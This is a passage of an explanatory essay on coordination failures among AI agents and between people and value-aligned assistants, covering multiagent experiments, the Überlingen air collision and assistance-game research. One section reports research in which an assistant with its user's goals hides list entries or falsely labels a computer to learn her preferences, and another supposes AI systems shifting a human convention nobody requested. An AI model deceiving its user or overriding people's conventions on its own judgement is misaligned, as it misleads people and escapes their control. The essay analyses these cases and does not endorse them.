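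Agents can also fail to share a decisive fact even when they show no sign of bargaining. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts that only one agent or another knew favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

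Anthropic compares this with human groups, which tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Someone who knows a decisive fact has to realize that the others lack it, mention it, and persuade them to change their minds.

### Larger teams that do better

Large teams can succeed when their members don't depend much on one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, built tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw. A team of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens (word fragments), compared with 21 flaws and 6.5 million tokens for agents working independently.

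That comparison favors the team, because the independent agents had to search each project's core code while the team could search anywhere. On the core code alone, the two approaches found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of text. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so using both approaches would have found more than using either alone. An agent that missed a flaw also did not harm the other agents' work.

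Anthropic then asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game, where one agent's changes could easily break another's. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 team proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 team 980, but both merged few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

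Dividing up the work is a sensible way to reduce how much the agents have to agree on, but it doesn't ensure a good result. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and speeds that didn't suit people. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

Copies can also make the same choice when they need to differ. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A forum can help only if agents look at it before they choose.

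### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. Everyone involved wanted the aircraft to pass safely. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, shows how instructions meant to prevent a collision contributed to it.

A Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev passenger jet were flying at the same height on crossing routes. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also had TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their systems instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

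| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| **21:34:42** | TCAS warned both crews about nearby traffic. |
| **21:34:49** | The controller began telling the Tupolev crew to descend. |
| **21:34:56** | TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Tupolev crew had begun to descend, and the Boeing crew did so about two seconds later. |
| **21:34:59** | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS said to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. |
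| **21:35:03** | The controller told the Tupolev crew again to descend, and they acknowledged it. |
| **21:35:19** | The Boeing crew reported a "TCAS descent", but the controller didn't notice the message. |
| **21:35:24** | TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb faster. |
| **21:35:32** | The aircraft collided. |

The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. He was also handling a delayed Airbus on another frequency, and a call from its crew overlapped with the Boeing's report. He didn't know what TCAS instructions either crew had received. Even if he had heard the report, he would have had only 13 seconds, and the BFU doubts he could have worked out a safe new instruction in that time.

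Other messages failed too. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about the conflict more than two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by phone. Technicians had switched off the main phone system for maintenance, and the backup had a fault. The Zurich controller also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

More talk might have prevented the collision, but the crews also lacked a shared rule for handling conflicting instructions. One crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If both had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. According to the BFU, the controller's late instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened.

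The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reported that each crew had followed its own country's standard procedures. International rules left room for both choices by letting pilots use their "best judgement" in a traffic conflict. BFU found that the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The causes it listed for the accident included incomplete and partly contradictory TCAS rules, the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the TCAS instruction, and failures in air traffic control.

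Following TCAS was a better rule than following the controller, because TCAS units coordinate their instructions with each other, while a controller may not know those instructions until a pilot reports them. In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) set out that priority in its procedures for pilots, which also forbid manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction. In March 2003, ICAO adopted a related change on airlines' TCAS policies and training, which applied from that November. In 2004, BFU still asked for uniform and unambiguous rules.

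A safety bulletin from EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organization, describes another encounter in which a controller's instructions contradicted TCAS. Both crews followed TCAS and reported it, and the controller acknowledged their reports without giving new instructions. At their closest, the aircraft were 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles horizontally.

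## Whether an AI system that shares our values also needs our conventions

The crews over Überlingen knew what they were both trying to achieve. An AI assistant usually has to work out what a person wants, and AI alignment researchers try to build systems that learn this correctly and act on it. If the researchers succeeded completely, the person and the assistant would share a goal in the strict sense, but they could still fail to coordinate, as the crews did, by following different rules.

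*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard model of this situation, which researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot both receive the reward *R*(*s*, *aᴴ*, *aᴿ*; *θ*), where *s* is the state of the world, *aᴴ* and *aᴿ* are their actions, and *θ* describes what the human wants. The human knows *θ* from the start. The robot starts out knowing only how likely each possible value of *θ* is, and has to learn more from what the human does. Because they share this reward, if the human wants coffee in the morning, the robot aims for the human to have coffee, not to have some itself.

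Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding an optimal pair of policies, one for each player, is equivalent to a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator, who gives both players their instructions before the human learns *θ*. They acknowledge that programming both players this way is "clearly infeasible in reality", and they leave the choice among several optimal pairs to later work.

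### Paperclips and staples

The main example is an office-supply game. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A machine watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple 1 − *θ*. At first the machine considers every value of *θ* between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.48 and a staple at 0.52:

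| Person makes | Value | Machine then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 staples** | 1.04 | 90 staples | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| **1 of each** | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making two staples would be worth slightly more to her immediately, but the machine would infer that she cares mainly about staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, and the machine's output is worth 3.20 more to her.

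Signalling gives a higher total whenever 51 is greater than both 92*θ* and 92(1 − *θ*), so *θ* must lie between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. Outside that range, she does best by making two of whichever item she prefers. If all values of *θ* are equally likely, signalling adds only about 0.27 to an average total of 69.

Only the person has to adjust, because the machine doesn't need to recognise that she is signalling. Even if it assumes that people always make whatever is worth most to them, it infers that *θ* is exactly 0.5 when she makes one of each, and then makes 50 of each.

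A different machine could cause a much larger loss. Suppose it has learned from earlier partners to respond to two staples with 90 paperclips, and to two paperclips with 90 staples. This reversed code is also an equilibrium, because a person who knew about it would do best to use it. But suppose a person doesn't know about it and values a paperclip at 0.9 and a staple at 0.1. She will make two paperclips and get 90 staples, for a total of 1.8 + 9 = 10.8 instead of 1.8 + 81 = 82.8. The machine receives the same 10.8, so it has no incentive to work against her.

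Few designers would build such a machine, since making the thing you like is a natural way to show that you like it. But many signals, such as the light in Cat and Dog, have no natural meaning.

### Is the person teaching or just acting?

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that a person benefits when the machine understands her, so she has a reason to act in ways that help it do so. The machine then has a reason to interpret her actions as deliberate hints. But people don't always act this way, and a machine can misjudge whether someone is trying to teach it.

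*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches a person walk across a garden to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass, to show the robot that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts out believing there is a 50% chance that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes she is just walking, it lowers that probability to (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3. If it assumes she is teaching, it lowers it to 0, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If she was in fact only walking, the teaching assumption makes the robot certain of something she never meant to convey, while the walking assumption leaves it with enough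 doubt to ask.

Milli and Dragan proved a general ranking for games with a shared payoff. It runs from the best combination to the worst, though neighbouring ones can tie:

1. The person teaches and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot assumes she is just acting.
3. The person just acts and the robot assumes this.
4. The person just acts and the robot assumes teaching.

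The proof has three steps. The first combination is at least as good as the second because the robot in the first gives its best reply to a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because, when the robot takes actions literally, teaching by definition does no worse than just acting. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal robot gives its best reply to someone who just acts.

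A robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching never gets a better result than one that wrongly assumes they aren't. This doesn't quite settle which mistake loses more, because people who teach also make better results possible. An example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows the difference.

A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and only the person knows which. She places the second-to-last block and the robot places the last. For the first shape, her block has to go at the side. For the second, it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the robot's initial probability for the first shape is *b*, and it assumes she isn't trying to signal and is equally likely to choose any placement that works. Seeing her choose the side then raises the probability only to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). With *b* = 0.25 this is 0.4, so the robot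 still builds the second shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the first shape becomes impossible. So if she wants the first shape, she can't get it, even though the robot only aims to help her.

A robot that assumes teaching reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have made this clear by choosing the top. It takes a block at the side to mean the first shape. With *b* = 0.25, these are the chances that the pair builds the right shape:

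| | Person just acts | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot assumes she just acts** | 75% | 75% |
| **Robot assumes she teaches** | 62.5% | 100% |

These figures fit Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the robot loses 12.5 percentage points when it wrongly assumes that a person is teaching and 25 when it misses a real attempt to teach, so it should assume teaching if more than a third of its partners teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this assumption also gives people more control, because they can then get any of the possible shapes, but that is true only of people who know how the robot will interpret them.

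People who try to teach may also not do it the way a robot is programmed to expect. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who walked a character across a grid with tiles of three colors. Each color could be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible sets of rules. One group only collected points, while the other knew that a learner would study their routes and that they would also be paid for the learner's points. A simulated robot then tried to infer the rules from each route.

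As expected, the worst combination was a robot that assumed teaching and people who were just acting. But even with people who were teaching, the robot that assumed they were just acting did slightly better, though not statistically significantly so. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, a drop too small to explain its poor results with real people. They concluded that people also differed from the model in ways they hadn't identified.

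A more accurate model of behavior didn't fix the problem. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict actions better and still be worse for inferring goals. It may gain accuracy on actions that already make the goal obvious, while missing a slight difference in the actions that are hard to interpret.

### Learning how people actually build

For a long time, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. The person and the assistant both gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake.

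Their assistant learns to predict both the finished house and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to plan. To train it, the researchers needed simulated people. They tried several kinds, using recordings of five people for those that imitated human play:

| Simulated person | Error in predicting real people's actions | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner that maximizes points** | 6.85 | 100% |
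| **Imitation of recorded people** | 1.89 | 41% |
| **Imitation combined with planning** | 1.98 | 75% |
| **Real people** | – | 80% |

Assistants trained with simulated people who only maximized points did worst when working with the other simulated people. The point-maximizers had the right goal but pursued it differently from real people, so the assistants that practised with them learned to interpret the wrong habits.

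Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used the combined model and tested it with 16 people. Each person built the same house alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert who couldn't see the blueprint either. On a five-point scale, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. With the new assistant, they also had to place or break significantly fewer blocks themselves.

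People were especially impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra row. Taken literally, breaking one block shows only that this block is wrong, but the assistant had learned what people usually mean when they break a block, without anyone writing down a rule.

The assistant treats the person's way of playing as fixed and looks for the best response to it. The assistant doesn't have to decide which convention to use, because the person has already chosen one. This approach works less well if the person is also adapting to the assistant.

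In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an AI assistant who both learn over many rounds. The person's wishes can change from round to round, and the assistant sees only her actions and the reward. Because finding the best joint strategy can take impractically long, the researchers compare the pair's score with about 63% of the best possible total. They proved that the shortfall from this benchmark grows no faster than roughly *T*^(3/4) over *T* rounds. If the two start with a shared table that translates sequences of the person's actions into strategies for the assistant, the limit falls to roughly *T*^(1/2). Ignoring constants and slower-growing terms, these limits are 1,000 and 100 points after 10,000 rounds.

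These are upper limits, so they don't prove that a pair without the table must learn more slowly, but they fit the idea that a small agreement in advance can greatly reduce the learning needed. In the first method, the person changes strategy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly. Real people don't follow an algorithm that guarantees this, but a designer can at least make sure that the assistant adapts.

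### When a helpful assistant hides something

In all these games, both sides can see the state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side sees only part of that state, and finds that an assistant with exactly the person's goals may sometimes do best by hiding information from her.

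In one example, a person wants to install software that comes in ten versions, and she asks an assistant for a list of the available ones. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best move is to remove every version that won't work, so that she can pick any of the remaining ones.

She learns less from the shorter list than from the full one unless she knows the assistant's rule, in which case she learns more, because she can infer that a missing entry is either unavailable or incompatible. She can choose well either way, but if she needs a particular version and doesn't know the rule, she may waste an afternoon trying to find out why it's missing.

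Another example comes closer to deception. A person is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors and only a little about the brand of its ordinary processor. Neither computer has graphics processors, so her choice will show only which brand she prefers. The assistant will later have to choose a different computer for her, so it needs to know her preference about graphics processors. It can learn this by falsely labelling one of the two computers as having them and seeing which she picks.

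She and the assistant could avoid the false label with a convention. She could pick the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics processors" and the second to mean the opposite, regardless of what today's computers are like. Emmons and colleagues consider this unnatural, and they are surely right that nobody would do it without an agreement. Without a shared code, an assistant whose only goals are hers has a reason to mislead her.

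She could also tell the assistant what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues proved that if both sides can send unlimited messages without any time or effort, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant hides nothing and the person takes what she sees at face value. They add that real communication takes time and effort, and that people and assistants sometimes won't understand each other.

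An assistant may also hide details because people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is better, by either 1 point or 7, and the person is more likely to choose wrongly when the difference is small. In one model, she averages about 3.86 points if she reads a long manual that gives the exact difference, and 3.93 if she reads a short summary that gives only the better setting. Most people would welcome the summary, but they would probably want to know that the assistant had left something out.

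### Is alignment enough?

Hammond and colleagues argue that shared values are not enough, because capable, aligned agents with "arbitrarily similar objectives" may still produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". This is easy to confirm for agents with identical goals. If two oncoming drivers would each lose a million points, instead of scoring 0, for failing to pass each other, they agree completely on how terrible that would be but still have no reason to prefer left to right. The example proves that a disaster is possible, but doesn't show that it is likely.

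Much of the wider case against relying on alignment concerns agents with different goals. Critch and Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), question whether it is enough to study one person delegating to one AI system, and also discuss research problems in which many people delegate to many systems. Dafoe and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), call the relationship between a person and a machine "vertical" and the relationship between parties with separate interests "horizontal". They say that a person and a successfully aligned machine have purely common interests, which they consider "an edge case" among cooperation problems.

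If two companies are in a dispute, each may have an assistant that represents it faithfully, and the assistants may fight as hard as the companies would. That is a good reason to study more than alignment, but the fight comes from the companies' conflict of interest, so it doesn't show that a person and an assistant with the same values would fail to coordinate.

The main objection is that the remaining failures come from a lack of competence. An assistant that shares a person's values wants her to get home safely, so it has good reason to find out which side of the road people drive on. This is an ordinary fact, like the location of the nearest hospital, and the assistant doesn't need different values to learn it. Hammond and colleagues partly agree, since they expect more capable systems to miscoordinate less, though greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

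This objection is largely right, but a competent driver needs more than reasoning. The driver also needs evidence of what others do, and has to notice the need to find out.

Suppose an American asks an assistant to book a flight on "4/5", meaning April 5. The assistant reads the date in the British order, with the day first, and books May 4. A wrong ticket costs the traveller $400, and answering a question would take $2 worth of her time, so the assistant should ask whenever it puts the chance of a mistake above 2/400, or 0.5%. If it knows that both orders exist, it will almost certainly ask. If it has only seen the British order, it will put the chance at zero and book the flight without asking. It could make this mistake even if it cared about her $400 as much as she does.

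Whether that assistant is aligned depends on what the word means:

| Meaning of "aligned" | Is the assistant aligned? |
|---|---|
| **It tries to do what the person wants** | Yes |
| **It values every outcome as the person does** | Yes |
| **What it does turns out well for the person** | No |

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the first meaning. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he described "intent alignment" as an AI system trying to do what you want it to do. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he wrote that he had no strong view on what "alignment" should refer to, but that this problem needs its own name to separate it from others, such as understanding what humans want. Hammond and colleagues also use a "thin" meaning, under which a system acts on the values and preferences of the person it serves. They note that some writers use a "thick" meaning, which includes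 the idea that the system's actions are good.

So two people may agree about everything the assistant knows and does, and disagree about whether a fully aligned system could book the wrong flight only because they mean different things by "aligned". Someone who says that learning human conventions is part of alignment may also just be using the third meaning.

But people sometimes care about a convention for its own sake. Hardly anyone minds whether their country writes the day or the month first, but many people would be offended by a guest who kept their shoes on in a home where everyone takes them off, even if the floor stayed clean. For them, following the convention is part of a good outcome. A household robot that saw no value in following it would not share their values, even under the second meaning.

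Other disagreements are about facts, so new definitions can't settle them. They include how often capable systems will notice an ambiguity, whether they will have time to ask, and how much damage the first mistake will do. The evidence so far is mixed. Recent language models write programs that work well with unfamiliar partners in cooperative cooking games, but in the game Cat and Dog some of the same models risk using a private code that their partner may not share. Coding agents that can talk freely still break each other's work. Time to ask also depends on the task, since an assistant that books flights can usually ask, while a car that meets an ambulance has to use what it already knows.

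### Several assistants for one person

A person may soon have separate assistants for email, travel and money, all working towards the same goals. Emmons and colleagues leave games with several assistants to future work, but a simple example shows what the extra assistants add.

Suppose a person writes, "Move Wednesday's meeting forward two days," which some people would take to mean Monday and others Friday. One AI assistant tells the other participants the new date, and another books her train. Each has a 90% chance of understanding her correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 81% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time, and they disagree 18% of the time. She misses the meeting if they disagree, but if both are wrong, everyone still attends, though on an inconvenient day.

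If the travel assistant takes the date from the calendar, the two assistants never disagree. They are right together 90% of the time and wrong together the other 10%. This rule doesn't make either assistant better at understanding her. One misreading now affects what both assistants do, which could be worse if they were handling something more dangerous than a meeting.

The problem is easier than the two drivers', because the assistants have an owner who can set the rule. But she has to know that they need one. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents must recognize when they need to coordinate and on what, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation. Agents with different tools must also use the same words for the same actions. For example, one assistant may be able to move a meeting, while another can only cancel it and create a new one. Both may report that they "changed" the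 meeting, but the second has also sent everybody a cancellation.

### Whose conventions?

If AI systems should follow human conventions, they will sometimes have to follow bad ones. Suppose everyone in a town plays Hi-Lo and chooses Low by habit, so they earn 1 each time instead of the 2 they would earn if everyone chose High. If a newcomer chooses High, both players earn nothing, so an assistant that wants the best for its partners should choose Low too. If every AI system does this, they help keep the worse convention going.

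Now suppose that AI systems make up 40% of the partners people meet, and that they all choose High. A person who keeps choosing Low earns 0.6 on average, while one who switches to High earns 0.8. People therefore have a reason to switch, and once they all do, everyone earns 2. But until they switch, they earn 0.6 instead of the 1 they used to earn. If AI systems make up only 20% of partners, Low still earns more than High, 0.8 against 0.4, so people have no reason to switch and the AI systems only make everyone worse off.

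A few companies could therefore change a convention for everybody, even if nobody had asked them to. They could also be wrong about which convention is better. A rule that seems pointless to an outsider may be useful in a way that the outsider's list of payoffs leaves out. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Hadfield-Menell and others suggesting that even "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, can help a group adapt by giving its members more information about one another. In the town, it would be safer for the machines to propose High, explain why, and keep choosing Low until people agreed to change.

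Following the most common convention is unfair to people who use another one. If 80% of an assistant's users write the month first and it always reads dates that way, it misreads every ambiguous date from the other 20%. The same people bear all the mistakes, even though the assistant's average accuracy is respectable. The assistant could guess the order from a person's location or language, but this requires personal information, and a British person living in Boston may use either order.

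When people from both groups work together, neither date order suits everyone. An assistant that writes to both can avoid the problem by spelling out "5 April", which means the same thing to all of them. There is no such neutral option for which side of the road to drive on. A car that crosses a border between left-hand and right-hand traffic has to change sides, even though its passengers' goals have not changed.
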